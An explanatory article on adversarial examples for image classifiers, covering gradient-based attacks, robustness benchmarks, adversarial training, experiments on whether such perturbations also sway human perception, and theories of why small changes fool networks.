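# Why image classifiers are fooled by altered images that people still recognise

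## How a small change to an image misleads a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "container ship". Most classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of multiplications and additions. The constants in these calculations, called weights, come from training on a large collection of pictures that people have already labelled. On standard tests of object recognition, the best classifiers do as well as people or better. But someone who knows the weights can take a photograph that the network classifies correctly and change its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the network returns a different label, sometimes with more confidence than it gave the correct one.

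Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect in deep networks and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered on purpose, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. In their best-known demonstration, the researchers took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classified correctly, and altered each one until AlexNet classified it as an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

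An adversarial image has little in common with a deepfake, which is a synthetic or doctored picture meant to deceive people. People see the same thing in an adversarial image as in the original, and only the model's answer changes. Fooling images, by contrast, show people nothing recognisable, only static or abstract patterns, but a model still assigns them to a class with high confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes how an evolutionary search can produce them. Even when the search used the average confidence of three different networks, it reached at least 90% for 231 of 1,000 classes.

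### From pixels to an answer

The network receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Two collections of pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, recur in this research. CIFAR-10 holds pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, in ten classes. ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly read them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, which makes 1/255 the smallest change the file can record.

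The first layer of the network multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the products in many different combinations, and puts a simple bend into each sum, for instance by replacing every negative result with zero. The next layer does the same with the results of the first, and so on through dozens of layers. The last layer produces one score for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities:

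p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here x is the picture, k is a class, and the sum runs over all the classes. If the scores for "panda", "gibbon" and "bus" are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the network's answer is "panda".

The probabilities from this formula always add up to 100%, so even a picture of nothing gets a label. Because the formula uses exponentials, it turns a modest lead in score into near-certainty. With only two classes, for example, a lead of 5 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 99.3%. A classifier's "confidence" depends on the gaps between scores, so it can be high even when there isn't much evidence for the answer.

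The weights start out random. Training adjusts them so as to reduce a number called the loss, which for classifiers is nearly always the cross-entropy:

J(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x)

In this formula, θ stands for all the weights and y for the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a panda, 1.41 if it shows a gibbon and 2.41 if it shows a bus. The loss falls to zero only when the classifier assigns 100% to the correct label.

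Minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising the likelihood, which is the probability the network assigns to its training data. If the training examples are independent, the probability the network assigns to all N labels is the product p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₂) × … × p(y_N | x_N). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the sum of the N losses is minus the logarithm of this likelihood, and it is smallest when the likelihood is largest.

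Training with softmax and cross-entropy yields what Szegedy and colleagues describe as a conditional distribution of the label given the input, which makes the network a discriminative classifier. The training objective has no term for how probable a picture is, or for how the network classifies pictures that are close to the training examples but not among them. Practitioners had mostly assumed that the network would still classify these nearby pictures correctly, since a tiny change to a picture hardly ever changes what it shows. That assumption proved wrong when a network classified slightly altered pictures of other things as ostriches.

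### Following the gradient

A training program reduces the loss by computing the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can use the same method but keep the weights fixed and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

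x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each of its entries is positive or negative. Every pixel value therefore moves by the same amount ε, up where that raises the loss and down where that raises the loss. The reason for throwing away the sizes is simple. For a small perturbation η the loss rises by roughly the sum of η_i · g_i over all pixel values, where g_i is the gradient for value i. If no η_i may exceed ε, each term of the sum is largest when η_i goes to its limit in the direction of g_i, however small g_i happens to be. (Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of so crude a step as evidence that networks behave almost linearly.)

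An example from Goodfellow and colleagues has become the field's standard illustration. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they altered the photograph by one step with ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This ε matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image once GoogLeNet has converted the image to its own scale. The loss for the label "panda" rose from 0.55 to at least 5. The two photographs look the same to a person.

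The formula only moves the image away from "panda" along the slope of the loss, so nobody chose "gibbon" in advance. For an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a targeted variant, which replaces the correct label with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for t goes down. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and resetting any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original to that limit. This method is called projected gradient descent and is a standard attack in the field.

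The original search of 2013 instead fixed the wrong label first and looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce it. This is slower, but it allows a comparison with random noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.058 was enough to reduce one small network's accuracy on its training digits to 0%. Random noise of strength 0.3, about five times as much, caused errors on only 5% of them. Noise of strength 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. So these networks can tolerate large changes as long as nobody chooses the direction of the change. This also explains how ordinary testing could miss the weakness, since chance variations in lighting or camera noise are almost never in a harmful direction.

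All these attacks require the network's weights, but the images they produce often mislead other networks too, which makes the attacks more than a laboratory curiosity. An adversarial image is said to transfer when it was made against one model and also misleads another model, or a person. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks with different numbers of layers and between networks trained on separate halves of the data. The rates varied a lot. Digits altered against one small network misled a slightly smaller one 20.3% of the time, while digits altered against the smaller network misled the larger one 6.6% of the time. It is perhaps more surprising that any images transferred at all, since the researchers had looked for the smallest change that would work on the first network. Any explanation of adversarial images has to account for transfer, which a quirk of one training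 run could not produce.

### How much change is allowed

A large enough alteration can turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon, so a claim about adversarial images needs a limit on the alteration. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget, ε, and measure it in two main ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

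For CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets every value change by up to about 3% of its range. The usual L2 budget is 0.5. An attacker can spread that evenly over all 3,072 values, changing each by only about 2/255, or use it all to change a single value by half its range. For ImageNet, the usual L∞ budget is 4/255. This is cautious compared with *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which allowed up to 16/255 on ImageNet photographs on the grounds that people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

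Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may use the whole budget. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, an image counts only if no perturbation within the budget makes the model misclassify it. Even a tiny picture has far too many permitted changes to test them all, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. A better attack might still succeed on some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

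The gap also occurs in practice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lists a lower figure if a stronger attack is known. An add-on called MeanSparse, which damps small variations inside a finished network, appeared to raise the best CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under an attack adapted to the add-on, the figure fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it. Another defence's figure fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical proof, and networks with such proofs have so far been less accurate on unaltered pictures. One network on the list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, very close to its measured 32.64%, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

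### How robust the best classifiers are

A classifier without special training has practically no robustness. The ordinary network that RobustBench keeps for comparison correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, but 0.0% of those altered within the L∞ budget. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* also reports 0.00% for the same network under the L2 budget. On ImageNet, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* reports that an attack steering each photograph towards its least likely class made Inception v3, a widely used network, misclassify most of the photographs it had classified correctly, even with small budgets.

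The remedy that has lasted is adversarial training: making adversarial images against the model during training and training it on them with their correct labels. Written as a formula, the usual aim of minimising the average of J(θ, x, y) becomes

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ within the budget of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, training on an equal mix of original and attacked pictures, and the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on pictures with random noise of the same size, which left the error rate at 86% to 90%. Training has to include the worst changes, and random noise seldom comes close to them. This takes much more computation than ordinary training because every step includes an attack.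 According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a training step with the common ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Those researchers also trained the CIFAR-10 network that ranks first in an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard. Its accuracy is 93.68% on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under L∞ attacks of size 8/255, compared with 44.04% under the same attacks for the 2018 entry by Madry and colleagues. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models from the leaderboard, gives 87.28% as the best AutoAttack accuracy under the L2 budget. For ImageNet under L∞ 4/255, it gives 62.12%.

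The last two figures are for networks with the MeanSparse add-on, tested only with AutoAttack. They may well be somewhat too high, because attacks adapted to the add-on have lowered its results on CIFAR-10 and, according to RobustBench, from 44.78% to 42.25% on the related CIFAR-100. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four robust ImageNet networks without the add-on, with scores of 42.2% to 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 photographs. The state of the art on ImageNet looks to be near 60%.

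That robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs. The ImageNet network that scored 62.12% classifies 78.80% of them correctly, while the best classifier without adversarial training reaches 91.0%. Part of that gap comes from differences in design and training data. The newest model in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024, which may mean that progress has stalled, or only that fewer people submit models.

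After more than a decade of work, an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range can still make the best network on the list misclassify about a fifth of the pictures in a simple ten-class problem, in addition to the 6% it gets wrong without an attack. Researchers disagree about the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that thousands of tiny pixel changes, all pushing a score the same way, add up to a large change. Another explanation is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people do not use and that a small perturbation can reverse. Others suspect the problem is that classifiers model only the labels, and expect models of the pixels themselves to be more resistant. Salvatore and colleagues point to the enormous range of images that a network confidently labels "cat", most of which no person would call a cat, which raises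 doubts about whether classifiers have concepts of objects at all. Experience may also matter, since people learn from years of seeing things move, together with touch, sound and language, while a classifier learns from labelled still images. Or the way the eye and brain process images may protect people.

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would classify only about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. This complicates all of the accounts above, which assume that people are not fooled.

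## How stable human recognition is

Most of the evidence that people are immune to adversarial images is informal. A researcher alters a photograph of a panda, still sees a panda in the result, and concludes that the change has no effect on people. This check would miss a perturbation that made the animal look slightly more like a gibbon without changing anyone's answer. It also covers only changes computed to mislead a network, and other changes may mislead people.

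If an adversarial image is defined as one on which a person and a model disagree, no image can count as adversarial for people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether people are immune to adversarial images in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), so they used a different rule. They counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label that people had given the unaltered photograph. This rule works as long as the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows, which is doubtful in some later experiments.

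### Glimpses of an altered picture

Since nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer. They searched for perturbations that misled ten ImageNet networks at once, because an image that misleads many networks is more likely to mislead another. They placed an extra layer in front of each network. The layer blurs the picture increasingly towards its edges, much as the eye does when a person looks at the centre. This kept the search from relying on detail the eye never picks up.

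Each of the 38 participants chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog", "spider" and "snake", or "broccoli" and "cabbage". The picture stayed on the screen for 63 to 71 milliseconds, and a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns then replaced it. People who see a picture this briefly make mistakes even on ordinary photographs, so a weak influence can show up as a few extra errors. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. The noise was visible, but people with unlimited time generally still gave the correct label.

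To test whether visible noise causes errors simply by making a picture harder to read, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its photograph. This preserves the amount of noise but destroys its alignment with the picture. Two networks that had not been used to make the perturbations correctly classified 85% to 95% of the pictures with upside-down noise, but only 6% to 17% of those with aligned noise. People's accuracy fell much less. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) republished the same data and estimated that aligned noise raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. Of the 35 participants who classified cats and dogs, 22 did worse with aligned noise than with upside-down noise.

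In another part of the experiment, neither available answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog", this time with a budget of 40/255, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation were only noise to people, they would choose the class it targeted half the time. They chose it more often than that for all three pairs of classes. Elsayed and colleagues found this bias in quick answers, but in slow ones it was not statistically significant.

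So the perturbations contained something that people also took as a sign of the target class, at least when they saw the image only briefly. Elsayed and colleagues chose brief glimpses partly because they leave the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the ten networks lacked. With more time, these connections may correct the first impression and make people truly more robust. But people with more time may also be just as vulnerable to other kinds of perturbation, which a search using networks without feedback does not find. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities.

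### Comparing two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues, a team that includes everyone from the earlier one, set out to measure the influence of smaller perturbations with no time limit. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, of an omelette for example, each with a different perturbation, and had to pick the one that looked more like a cat. Both copies stayed on the screen until the participant chose. The researchers used this comparison because asking what an altered photograph shows would reveal little, as people would name the object in it. Here both copies show an omelette, so neither answer is wrong and any consistent preference has to come from the perturbations.

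The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three versions of the experiment, which differed in the choice of the two perturbations:

- **More cat or less cat.** The photograph really did show a cat. One perturbation raised the networks' probability for "cat" and the other lowered it. The question is a natural one, but people could answer it by picking the sharper of two cats.
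- **A perturbation or its mirror image.** One copy of a photograph of something else had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The amount of noise is identical. The aligned copies did look more distorted to people, but a separate test found that distortion did not explain their choices.
- **Cat or truck.** One copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other a perturbation towards "truck". In alternate blocks, participants picked the copy that looked more like a cat or the copy that looked more like a truck. Someone who always went for the sharper or noisier copy would pick the same one both times and score exactly 50%. The drawback is that the question sounds like nonsense when the photograph shows an omelette.

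In all three versions, people's choices matched the networks' predictions more often than chance. Averaged over the four budgets, the excess over 50% was 3 to 5 percentage points in the first version and 5 to 7 points in the other two. It grew with the budget but was still detectable at 2/255, where participants in the last version made the predicted choice 52% of the time. That is the rate expected if the perturbation determined 4 choices in 100 and the rest were random. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time, equivalent to 71 choices in 100. Some of the difference comes from inattentive participants, whose random clicks pull the result towards 50%. Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor, and they had already excluded people who failed questions with an obvious answer.

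The experiment was large enough to detect a bias of two points, but a bias that small does not mean that people mistake an omelette for a cat. People made few errors when the researchers asked them to label single altered pictures, even at 16/255. Labelling becomes less accurate only at larger budgets. In an untimed test with cats and dogs at 32/255, the error rate was 13.5% with aligned noise and 8.9% with control noise, but the researchers concede that the aligned noise may simply have covered parts of the animals.

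The researchers also worry that somebody could, for example, alter a politician's photograph to look more trustworthy. A bias that is negligible for one viewer could add up over a large audience. This remains speculation, because the experiments tested only judgements about objects and animals.

How strongly a perturbation affects people also depends on the network it comes from. In another experiment at 16/255, participants compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of the picture directly. The two kinds of network were about equally accurate on ImageNet, but people more often picked the self-attention copy as the better likeness of the target. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, though edge strength correlated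 only weakly (0.16) with people's preferences. Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliable benefit from the blurring layer, although the earlier study had suggested it might help.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, kept the network's design the same but varied its training, and the effect on people became far larger. They used an ordinary version of ResNet50, a common convolutional network, and three versions adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. With each version they computed perturbations for photographs of nine kinds of animal. Participants recruited online saw an altered photograph for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and then picked one of nine labels in their own time.

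Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people, but those from the network trained with a budget of 3 disrupted their recognition. At an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the animal in the original photograph. When the researchers targeted a particular wrong animal, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The disruption was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste does not explain it.

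The size of the change does not explain it either. Gaziv and colleagues report that people's recognition withstands random noise up to the same budget of 30. When they mixed in part of a real photograph of the target animal, up to that budget, people reported the target no more often than for unaltered pictures. The starting picture made only a moderate difference, with a success rate of 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and 70% for pure noise. The researchers call these short routes from one perceived category to another "wormholes".

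A budget of 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a picture, changes each value by 30/√150,528, or 0.077, which is about 20 of 255 grey levels. A budget of 3, which researchers commonly use for adversarial training on ImageNet, changes each value by about 2 grey levels. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 covers less than a quarter of the distance between them, but a change of 20 grey levels is still visible. Concentrated on a quarter of the picture, the same budget allows changes of about 40 grey levels there, which may be enough to sketch in an ear or a fin.

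Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers even without a time limit, but it is unclear whether those people were making mistakes. If somebody looks at an altered photograph of a dog and reports a frog, the picture may now look more like a frog. Elsayed and colleagues could treat the original label as correct because unhurried viewers still gave it. Without that check, there is no obvious way to decide which label is correct, a difficulty that Elsayed and colleagues foresaw for any attempt to fool people without a time limit. An adversarially trained network that labels the picture "frog" may likewise be no more wrong than the people are. Gaziv and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that people and these networks respond to similar patterns than that people are easy to deceive. It does show that human recognition is not stable under every change of this size.

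The agreement is incomplete. People typically needed about twice the perturbation strength that a network needed to be disrupted at the same rate. Gaziv and colleagues made this comparison using a sibling of the network that had guided the perturbations, with the same design and adversarial training but different random starting weights. The factor of two therefore applies to adversarially trained networks. The gap between people and ordinary networks is much wider, because an ordinary network's sibling was highly sensitive to perturbations that people hardly responded to.

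### Guessing the machine's label

Researchers also disagree about whether people can tell what a machine mistook a picture for. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures. In most of the eight experiments, they asked participants to guess those answers. Five experiments used fooling images. The other three used handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading surface textures.

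In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, participants shown a fooling image chose the machine's label over a random one 74% of the time. When there were 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants matched the machine more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify even these images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to the way of counting. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, random guessing produces one match on average, so a participant who matched the machine on two pictures and missed it on the other 46 counted as agreeing with it. Half of those with exactly one match counted as well. By this rule, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of pictures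 on which people and machine agreed, which gives a more modest impression:

| Pictures and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, name the picture | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
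| Static, match one of eight pictures to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine choices | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the classifier on as many as half of the images. The agreement came from a minority of the images, such as one labelled "chainlink fence" that does look like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

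Average agreement is still above chance in every row, but Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were making educated guesses. A fooling image that contains a glowing orange curve looks more like a volcano than like most random alternatives, but no more like a volcano than like a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. In the first of five new experiments, they showed participants ten of the fooling images with four labels each. Participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the three wrong labels were random, but 28.5% of the time when those labels shared some visible feature with the image, barely above the 25% expected by chance. The network had been more than 99% confident of its label when choosing from all 1,000 classes.

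The other experiments varied the images. For each of ten classes, the researchers took the most and the least convincing of five fooling images that the network classified with equal confidence. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most convincing images and below chance on the least convincing. Agreement was at chance for static-like images made to fool a digit classifier and for new static images made by following the gradients of two ImageNet networks. In the ImageNet set, agreement was not above chance for any single image. The researchers also selected images that at least nine of ten networks confidently gave the same label. When people chose between that label and look-alike alternatives, they agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance.

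The reply is convincing about fooling images. People can see that a pattern shares a colour or a curve with some object, and when they choose from a short list of labels, that resemblance can lead them to agree with the classifier. Zhou and Firestone themselves distinguish between looking like a thing and looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A classifier has to give every picture a label, so it cannot express this distinction.

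The dispute has less bearing on altered photographs. Most of the participants knew they were guessing a machine's answer, and in the experiment with digits they could not choose the original digit. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda, even with a forced choice. Paired comparisons four years later showed that perturbations of a similar size did influence people's choices, but extremely weakly.

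### Unequal access to networks and brains

In all these experiments, the attacker knew much less about the people than an attacker usually knows about a network. Every perturbation that people saw was made by attacking a network, and it affected people only as far as it transferred to them. Comparing the stability of human recognition under these transferred attacks with the 0% robust accuracy of an ordinary network under direct attack is therefore unfair. The estimate that people would classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly has the same limitation.

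A fairer test also limits the network to perturbations made using other networks. Both studies that did this with perturbations from ordinary networks found a large gap between networks and people, which unequal access alone does not explain. At a perturbation size of 32/255, networks other than the ten used to make the perturbations misclassified more than four-fifths of the pictures, while people who saw them only briefly made a few more errors than with the control noise. At 2/255, the perturbation influenced people's comparisons far less often than those of a network not used to make it.

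Even this comparison favours people, though, because the outside networks resembled the ones under attack much more than people do. They had similar designs and had learned from the same kind of labelled photographs, so they probably shared many of the same weaknesses. In the last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, choosing images on which nearly all the networks agreed did not make people any more likely to agree with them. This may mean that people lack the weakness, or that they have different weaknesses which no ordinary network would help an attacker find.

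Gaziv and colleagues give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. With the same budget and the same task, the measured human disruption went from almost nothing to about 90% when they replaced the ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. Before that experiment, it would have been easy to conclude that people were robust at a budget of 30. The researchers call their figures lower bounds, since an even better model of human vision might find smaller perturbations that work as well. They were encouraged to try by recordings from monkeys, in which single neurons were about as sensitive to tiny perturbations as units in adversarially trained networks. (Controversial stimuli, images on which two models confidently disagree, offer another way to compare models with people without access to the brain.)

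Zhou and Firestone point out that some perturbations that mislead a network are too small to change any pixel on a monitor, so they cannot affect a viewer, whatever concepts that viewer has. With perturbations large enough to display, at a few grey levels, no experiment here made unhurried people misname an object. But none of the experiments could search for the worst possible perturbation, so they do not rule out one that would.

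People respond to some of the same faint patterns as ordinary classifiers, and in the same direction, but much less strongly. When people name what is in a photograph, a few grey levels of noise have little effect compared with the object itself, whereas such noise can decide an ordinary classifier's answer. Adversarial training removes much of this difference, though people were still more stable by a factor of about two in Gaziv and colleagues' comparison. That factor comes from a single network design and from perturbations that people can see, and a better guide to human vision could make it smaller.

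## How tiny changes add up across many pixels

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial images to the number of pixels, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the classifier's output. Several later explanations also start from the number of pixels, or from the geometry of spaces with that many dimensions. An argument of this kind is flawed if it implies that no classifier could resist small perturbations, because people classify the same images and most small perturbations don't fool them.

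### The linearity argument

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the products. Suppose the sum, written w · x, is the lead of "panda" over "gibbon", so that the classifier answers "panda" when it is positive. A perturbation η changes the lead to

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

The gradient of the lead is the list of weights, so the fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight. The lead then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

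An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and every value shifts by 8/255, the lead falls by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7. Softmax turns a lead into odds by taking its exponential, so the odds fall by a factor of about 112. If the classifier had rated the picture ten times as likely to be a panda as a gibbon, it would now rate it about eleven times as likely to be a gibbon as a panda.

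If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, their effects mostly cancel. The lead typically moves by √150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.012, and the odds by about 1%. The harmful perturbation is 388 times as effective as the random one, although both change every value by the same amount. That ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it is higher for images with more pixels.

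The calculation leaves out the size of the initial lead. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the change per value that exactly reverses a linear classifier's score as 2|w · x| divided by the sum of the sizes of the weights. In the example that sum is about 150, so reversing a lead of 2.3 takes a change of 0.03 per value, roughly 8/255. Reversing a lead of 50 would take a change of two-thirds of the whole range. The same weights can produce a lead that large if the picture is bright where they are positive and dark where they are negative. A small change is enough only if real pictures give small scores compared with what the weights could produce, and a large number of pixels does not guarantee that.

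Tanay and Griffin made this objection with an experiment in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. The enlarged digits have 51 times as many pixels, so a perturbation has a larger effect on the score, but the digit's own score grows just as fast. To make the classifier misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed an L2 distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. If the change is spread evenly across the image, both distances alter each pixel by about 0.16 of its range, which is plainly visible.

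They also constructed two classes of pictures for which a linear classifier has no adversarial images, even though each picture has 10,000 pixels. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black past mid-grey towards white, which would change a person's answer too.

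So the argument also implies false conclusions if it rests only on linearity and the number of pixels. It still explains how small changes can add up, and why random noise is so much weaker than a chosen perturbation. It is also incomplete for deep networks. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks of many small steps work better than a single step. If a network were exactly linear, one step would already be the best possible attack.

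### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation concerns the boundary between two classes, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. Photographs occupy a small part of the space of all possible pictures, roughly like a thin sheet. The boundary has to cross the sheet in the right place to separate cats from dogs, but the training pictures hardly constrain the angle at which it crosses. It can tilt until it lies very close to the sheet and almost parallel to it. A small change that moves a photograph off the sheet is then enough to take it across the boundary.

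In one numerical example, the data had a variance of 1 in one direction and one-millionth in another. Tilting the boundary along the thin direction from 9 to 81 degrees moved only 0.2% of the data to the other side, so accuracy on ordinary pictures would hardly change. But the distance from a typical picture to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the angle, so it fell to about a sixth of its former value. If the data had no variance at all in the thin direction, the boundary could come arbitrarily close to the pictures without changing how any of them were classified.

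Real digits have such directions. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) considered hypothetical classifiers that misclassify every image beyond a flat boundary. When the boundary faced a direction in which MNIST digits hardly vary, 0.01% of digits were beyond it, and the average distance from a digit to an error was 0.084. When it faced the direction of greatest variation, 1% of digits were beyond it, and the average distance was 6.59. The second classifier makes 100 times as many ordinary mistakes, but an attacker has to change the average image far more to fool it.

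Unlike the linearity argument, this explanation can account for why classifiers are fooled and people are not, since a classifier may have a tilted boundary and people may not. It also suggests why adversarial training works. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that such training removes the tilt, so that the gradient points along the sheet of real images and perturbations start to look like parts of objects. That would fit the finding that people respond strongly to perturbations from adversarially trained networks and hardly at all to those from ordinary ones.

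It is less clear why a boundary tilts. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, meaning that the classifier fits accidental details of its training pictures. They found that a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the tilt, but their mathematics covers only linear classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues trained a deep network on so much data that overfitting is an unlikely cause, and still found adversarial inputs, including some that lay on the sheet.

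### Almost everything is near the edge

Researchers trained a network to tell apart two hollow spheres in 500 dimensions, centred on the same point, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million random points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A gradient search confined to the inner sphere still found misclassified points, on average only 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the researchers repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

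The cause is a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and a strip reaching 0.1 beyond the equator cover about 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, they cover all but about one 70-millionth of the surface. A point's height above the equator is one of its 3,072 coordinates, and since the squares of the coordinates must add up to 1, each coordinate is usually tiny. Nearly all points are therefore close to the equator, wherever the equator is drawn.

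Half a sphere is thus within a short step of nearly everything, and even a small set of errors is not far away. For any classifier of the spheres with error rate μ in n dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues showed that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, this comes to about 0.10. To double that distance, a classifier would have to cut its errors to fewer than 2 in a million. Three quite different networks all came close to the limit.

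One of these networks simply adds up the squares of a point's coordinates, each multiplied by a learned coefficient, and checks whether the total exceeds 1. It makes no errors if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside that range, yet its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. Errors are this rare because the coefficients that are too large and too small average out for a random point. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point along the axes with bad coefficients, so that they no longer average out.

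With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect solution. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a robust classifier for the two spheres. High dimension does not rule out robustness here, because the limit applies only to classifiers that make some mistakes.

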